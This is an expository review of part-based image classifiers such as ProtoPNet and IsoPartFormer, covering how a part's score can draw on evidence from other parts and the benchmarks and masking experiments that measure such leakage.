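The best-known part-based classifier is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It justifies a decision by matching areas of the picture with areas of training pictures: this looks like that. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, describe how it works:

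1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one for each position.
2. Each class has several prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same length. The program measures the distance d from a prototype to the vector at every position and converts it to a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + η)), where η is a tiny constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity in the picture.
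4. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities. The class's own prototypes start with a weight of 1 and all others with −0.5, and the last stage of training adjusts the weights.

Training also replaces each prototype with a feature vector from a training picture. As *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) explains, this lets the program display the matching training patch. To show the match in the new picture, the program enlarges the grid of similarities and draws a box around the highest 5–10% of values.

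Concept bottleneck models instead first predict attributes that people can name, such as "has a black bill", and then predict the class from those predictions. When an attribute belongs to a part, these models rely on the same assumption as ProtoPNet, that the evidence for the attribute comes from that part.

### How joint evidence can hide in a part's score

Suppose a classifier reports a score at the dog's ears, nose and eyes, but each score is a third of the score for the whole dog. With everything visible, the scores are 3, 3 and 3 whether the rule is SUM, ALL, ANY ONE or ANY TWO. Because they add up to 9, a reader would naturally assume the rule is SUM.

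*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) proposes two measurements that can reveal when a part's score depends on more than that part. One removes all the other parts and records how much the part's score changes. The other removes only the part and records how much of its score remains. Both values should be zero if the score comes from the part alone.

| What each position reports | Change when the other parts are missing | Score left when the part itself is missing |
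|---|---|---|
| 3 if its own part is visible | 0% | 0% |
| A third of SUM | 67% | 67% |
| A third of ALL | 100% | 0% |
| A third of ANY ONE | 0% | 100% |
| A third of ANY TWO | 100% | 100% |

Neither measurement is enough alone. Under ANY ONE, each part can supply the whole score, so removing the other parts doesn't change it, while under ALL the score drops to zero when the part itself is removed, because every part is required.

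### What is known about convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, the score of one part can depend on other parts because receptive fields are wide. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that in most networks used for ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field at the layer compared with the prototypes covers 100% of the image. The narrowest, in VGG19, covers about 70%. A box around the beak may therefore mark a feature that depends on every pixel. The paper's alternative, PixPNet, restricts the receptive field and displays the area that can influence each match.

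A wide receptive field makes leakage possible but doesn't prove that it occurs. Sacha and colleagues tested for it on the CUB bird photographs. For each picture, they took the prototype with the highest similarity, kept the pixels in its box fixed, and changed the pixels outside it in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the similarity. With a ResNet-34, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%. With VGG16, whose receptive field is narrower, the similarity fell by 7.0%. *ProtoQuant* (2026) lists the same measure among its tests of prototype networks.

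The 23.7% figure comes from a search for the most damaging changes, so it does not measure how much of an ordinary score comes from outside the box. The sensitivity also seems largely avoidable. Sacha and colleagues retrained the ResNet-34 version, covering random rectangles in the pictures and penalizing similarity maps that changed when everything outside the box was hidden. The fall in similarity shrank to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 76.5%.

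### Metonymy in vision transformers

Self-attention lets a transformer move information between parts more directly. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured the result in nine general-purpose transformers in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for something related to it, and here the feature at one part stands for the whole object.

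They divided each object into parts with PDiscoFormer, a network that finds parts without labels, and averaged a network's features over each part. They then trained a linear classifier on each part's features to predict the attributes of all the parts. For the head, part specificity is

PS(head) = accuracy on head attributes from head features − accuracy on head attributes from other parts' features

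The overall figure is the average over all named parts. Accuracy is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bird test used 248 attributes of seven parts in CUB, and the face test used 32 attributes of eight parts in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs.

With the recent network DINOv3, head features predicted wing attributes almost as well as wing features did, and vice versa. This alone doesn't prove leakage. If every bird's head matched its wings in colour, a feature computed only from the head would predict wing colour perfectly, and part specificity for colour would be zero.

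Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two ways of selecting a part. Late masking runs the network on the whole picture and then picks out the features at the part. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so the head's features, for example, come only from the head. This removes information that attention carried from the wings to the head, but leaves real correlations between heads and wings. The table shows part specificity for four of the networks.

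| Network | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised part specificity in all seven networks that allowed the comparison, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.7 for birds and 4 to 15 for faces. The bird scores stayed low even without leakage, probably because the colours of a bird's parts are correlated. Using only late masking would have made the leakage in birds look much worse than it is. Isolated parts are unfamiliar inputs for these networks and may produce poorer features, but poorer features should also hurt predictions from the correct part, so they don't easily explain the rise in specificity.

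### The cost of isolating parts

Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. A first transformer finds the parts, and a second processes each part separately and predicts the attributes. Strict masks normally block the training signal that would improve the part boundaries, so the best version computes its predictions with strict masks and its training signal with gradual ones. This raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 for birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 for faces. Speed fell from 310 to 143 images per second, because the second stage roughly doubles the computation.

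On chest X-rays, they checked how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had marked for it. The two-stage model raised this from 58% to 76%. The gain may not come from isolation, however, because a version with equally strict masks but no gradual training signal reached only 56%. The best version also produced larger parts, which are more likely to overlap the marked area because the test counts any contact.

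### Isolating the parts of finished classifiers

Tomczyk and colleagues isolated the parts in classifiers that already explain their decisions by parts. They kept each classifier's parts and decision rule but processed each part without the rest of the image. The table gives accuracy on CUB. ProtoViT is a prototype network designed for transformers.

| Classifier | Normal | Parts isolated | Isolated and retrained |
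|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |

These models are all transformers, including the version of ProtoPNet, so the figures don't apply to ProtoPNet's original convolutional design. Sum-of-Parts, which already runs its groups separately, lost only 5 points.

ProtoPNet kept its accuracy when the whole image was processed as one isolated region, so the procedure itself does not lower accuracy. But dividing the image into five compact regions unrelated to the explanation reduced accuracy to 57.5%, about as much as using five regions based on ProtoPNet's own parts. Some of the loss therefore comes from giving the network unfamiliar fragments, and Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of the decision that leaks. PDiscoFormer recovered after retraining, which also shows that isolated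 parts can contain most of the necessary evidence.

The two measurements from the dog example do not rely on accuracy. Replacing the other parts with mean colour changed ProtoPNet's part scores by 49%, and replacing the part itself left 84% of its score. For ProtoViT the figures were 10% and 83%. The 10% is weak evidence that ProtoViT's scores reflect each part alone, because its parts cover only 16% of the picture, so replacing the others leaves most of the image unchanged.

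A covered part can still produce a score of its own, so the fairest comparison is between two versions of the same network. Tomczyk and colleagues built IsoPartFormer, a classifier with isolated parts, and a version with the same parts but unrestricted attention. Replacing a part with the mean colour left 6% of its score in the isolated version and 86% in the other.

They also replaced one part of a bird with the same part of a bird from the classifier's second-choice species. With unrestricted attention, the new part's score still favoured the original species in 86% of 1,040 replacements, compared with 3% with isolated parts. This result is the clearest evidence of leakage, because the replacement is a real bird part rather than a blank patch.

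### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids the blank patches by using computer-rendered birds. It has 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail on a shared body, and its program can leave out any of these parts. For half of the 50,000 training images, the program removes up to five parts at random, so the classifier is also trained on incomplete birds. Training counts every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer.

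The benchmark's main tests work as follows:

- Single deletion removes each part in turn and compares the ranking of the falls in the logit with the ranking of the part scores. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 means no correlation.
- Completeness combines several checks. Some keep or remove all the parts that the explanation marks as important and see whether the predicted species changes. Another compares the marked parts with sets known to be enough to identify the species, and another penalises marking parts that hardly affect the logit.
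- Target sensitivity requests explanations for two other species that each share two different parts with the bird, and checks whether each explanation highlights the right parts.

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the published ProtoPNet code. The table shows some of the 24 original results and adds ProtoPNet's corrected scores.

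| Method and network | Completeness | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE (random masks), ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, original | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
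| ProtoPNet, corrected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

BagNet's lead is consistent with its use of narrow image windows. ProtoPNet's original single-deletion score of 0.24 would have meant that its highest-scoring parts tended to matter least. When Opłatek and colleagues also replaced the boxes with the underlying similarity maps, the score rose to 0.83, higher than any of the 24 original results. The benchmark therefore no longer supports the claim that ProtoPNet ranks parts badly.

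The boxes often miss the part they are meant to show. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 areas that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes. Only 51% contained the same kind of part as the prototype, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% included four or five parts.

FunnyBirds mainly tests parts one at a time. Single deletion assumes that a simplified model of the classifier handles each part separately, and Hesse and colleagues consider it "not yet sensible" to evaluate more than individual parts, since most explanations give each feature its own score. The completeness checks remove several parts together, but they record only whether the predicted species changes, not whether the parts interact. The dataset could support a much stronger test, because five parts give only 32 versions of each bird, and 16,000 renderings would be enough for every Harsanyi dividend for all 500 test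 birds.

### Whether context is a fault

Leakage can also help. Aniraj and colleagues compared an ordinary model's attribute predictions with those of the isolated second stage and with those from the summed logits of both stages.

| Model | Birds, average precision | Faces, average precision | X-rays, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated parts | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
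| Both stages added | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Isolating the parts reduced performance only slightly for birds but by 8.5 points for faces, where the rest of the face evidently helps to predict an attribute of one part. Adding the scores of the two stages gave the best results on all three datasets, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users need not choose between accuracy and faithful explanations. But the combined score again depends on the whole image, and isolation is guaranteed for only one of its two terms.

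*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) argues that using context is not a benefit. Pixels outside a bird's bill don't affect whether the bill is black, so a predictor that uses them may be relying on a correlation that won't hold elsewhere. The paper also reports that concept predictors can use features outside the relevant region even when the training data contain no such correlation.

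This argument is strong for attributes and weaker for classes. Whether a bill is black depends only on the bill, but a classifier may reasonably require ears, nose and eyes together before it outputs "dog". A network that only adds up isolated part scores cannot compute ALL. Context is legitimate evidence as long as the explanation assigns it to the group of parts that supplied it, not to one of them.

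Tomczyk and colleagues' IsoPartFormer divides the object into up to six isolated parts and adds a separate score for each of the 15 possible pairs, computed only from the two parts in the pair. The parts alone reached 90.8% accuracy on CUB, parts and pairs together reached 91.9%, and the version with unrestricted attention reached 92.6%, so strict isolation discards little useful evidence on these bird images. But the parts are large, and the score for a head can still depend on the beak and eyes in combination without showing it.

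The pair scores also don't measure interaction alone. When the researchers blocked attention between the two parts within each pair, accuracy stayed at 91.8% in matched runs. With that attention blocked, the pair score compares an average of the two parts' features with a prototype for the pair, so it can include evidence that each part would supply alone. A sum of part and pair scores also has no dividend for a group of three, so it can exactly reproduce only one of the four dog rules, SUM.

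Finding the parts remains a weak point because IsoPartFormer uses the whole image to do it. The correlation between a part's reported contribution and the effect of covering that part was 0.93 when the original parts were held fixed, but fell to 0.62 when IsoPartFormer found the parts again after each change.

### A test with independent parts

Researchers could use rendered birds to separate leakage from correlation without masking. The 50 FunnyBirds species are a small sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so some parts predict others by chance. A new training set could include every combination equally often, so that the beak does not predict the wings. Researchers would train convolutional and transformer versions of the same part-based classifier on this set. They would then change only the wings, keeping every pixel of the beak the same, and count any change in the beak's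 score as leakage.

Rendering all 32 versions of each bird would then show what kind of information leaks into a part's score from other parts. If the beak's score has a dividend for the wings alone, it includes separate evidence from the wings. If it has a dividend for the beak and wings together, it includes joint evidence from both.
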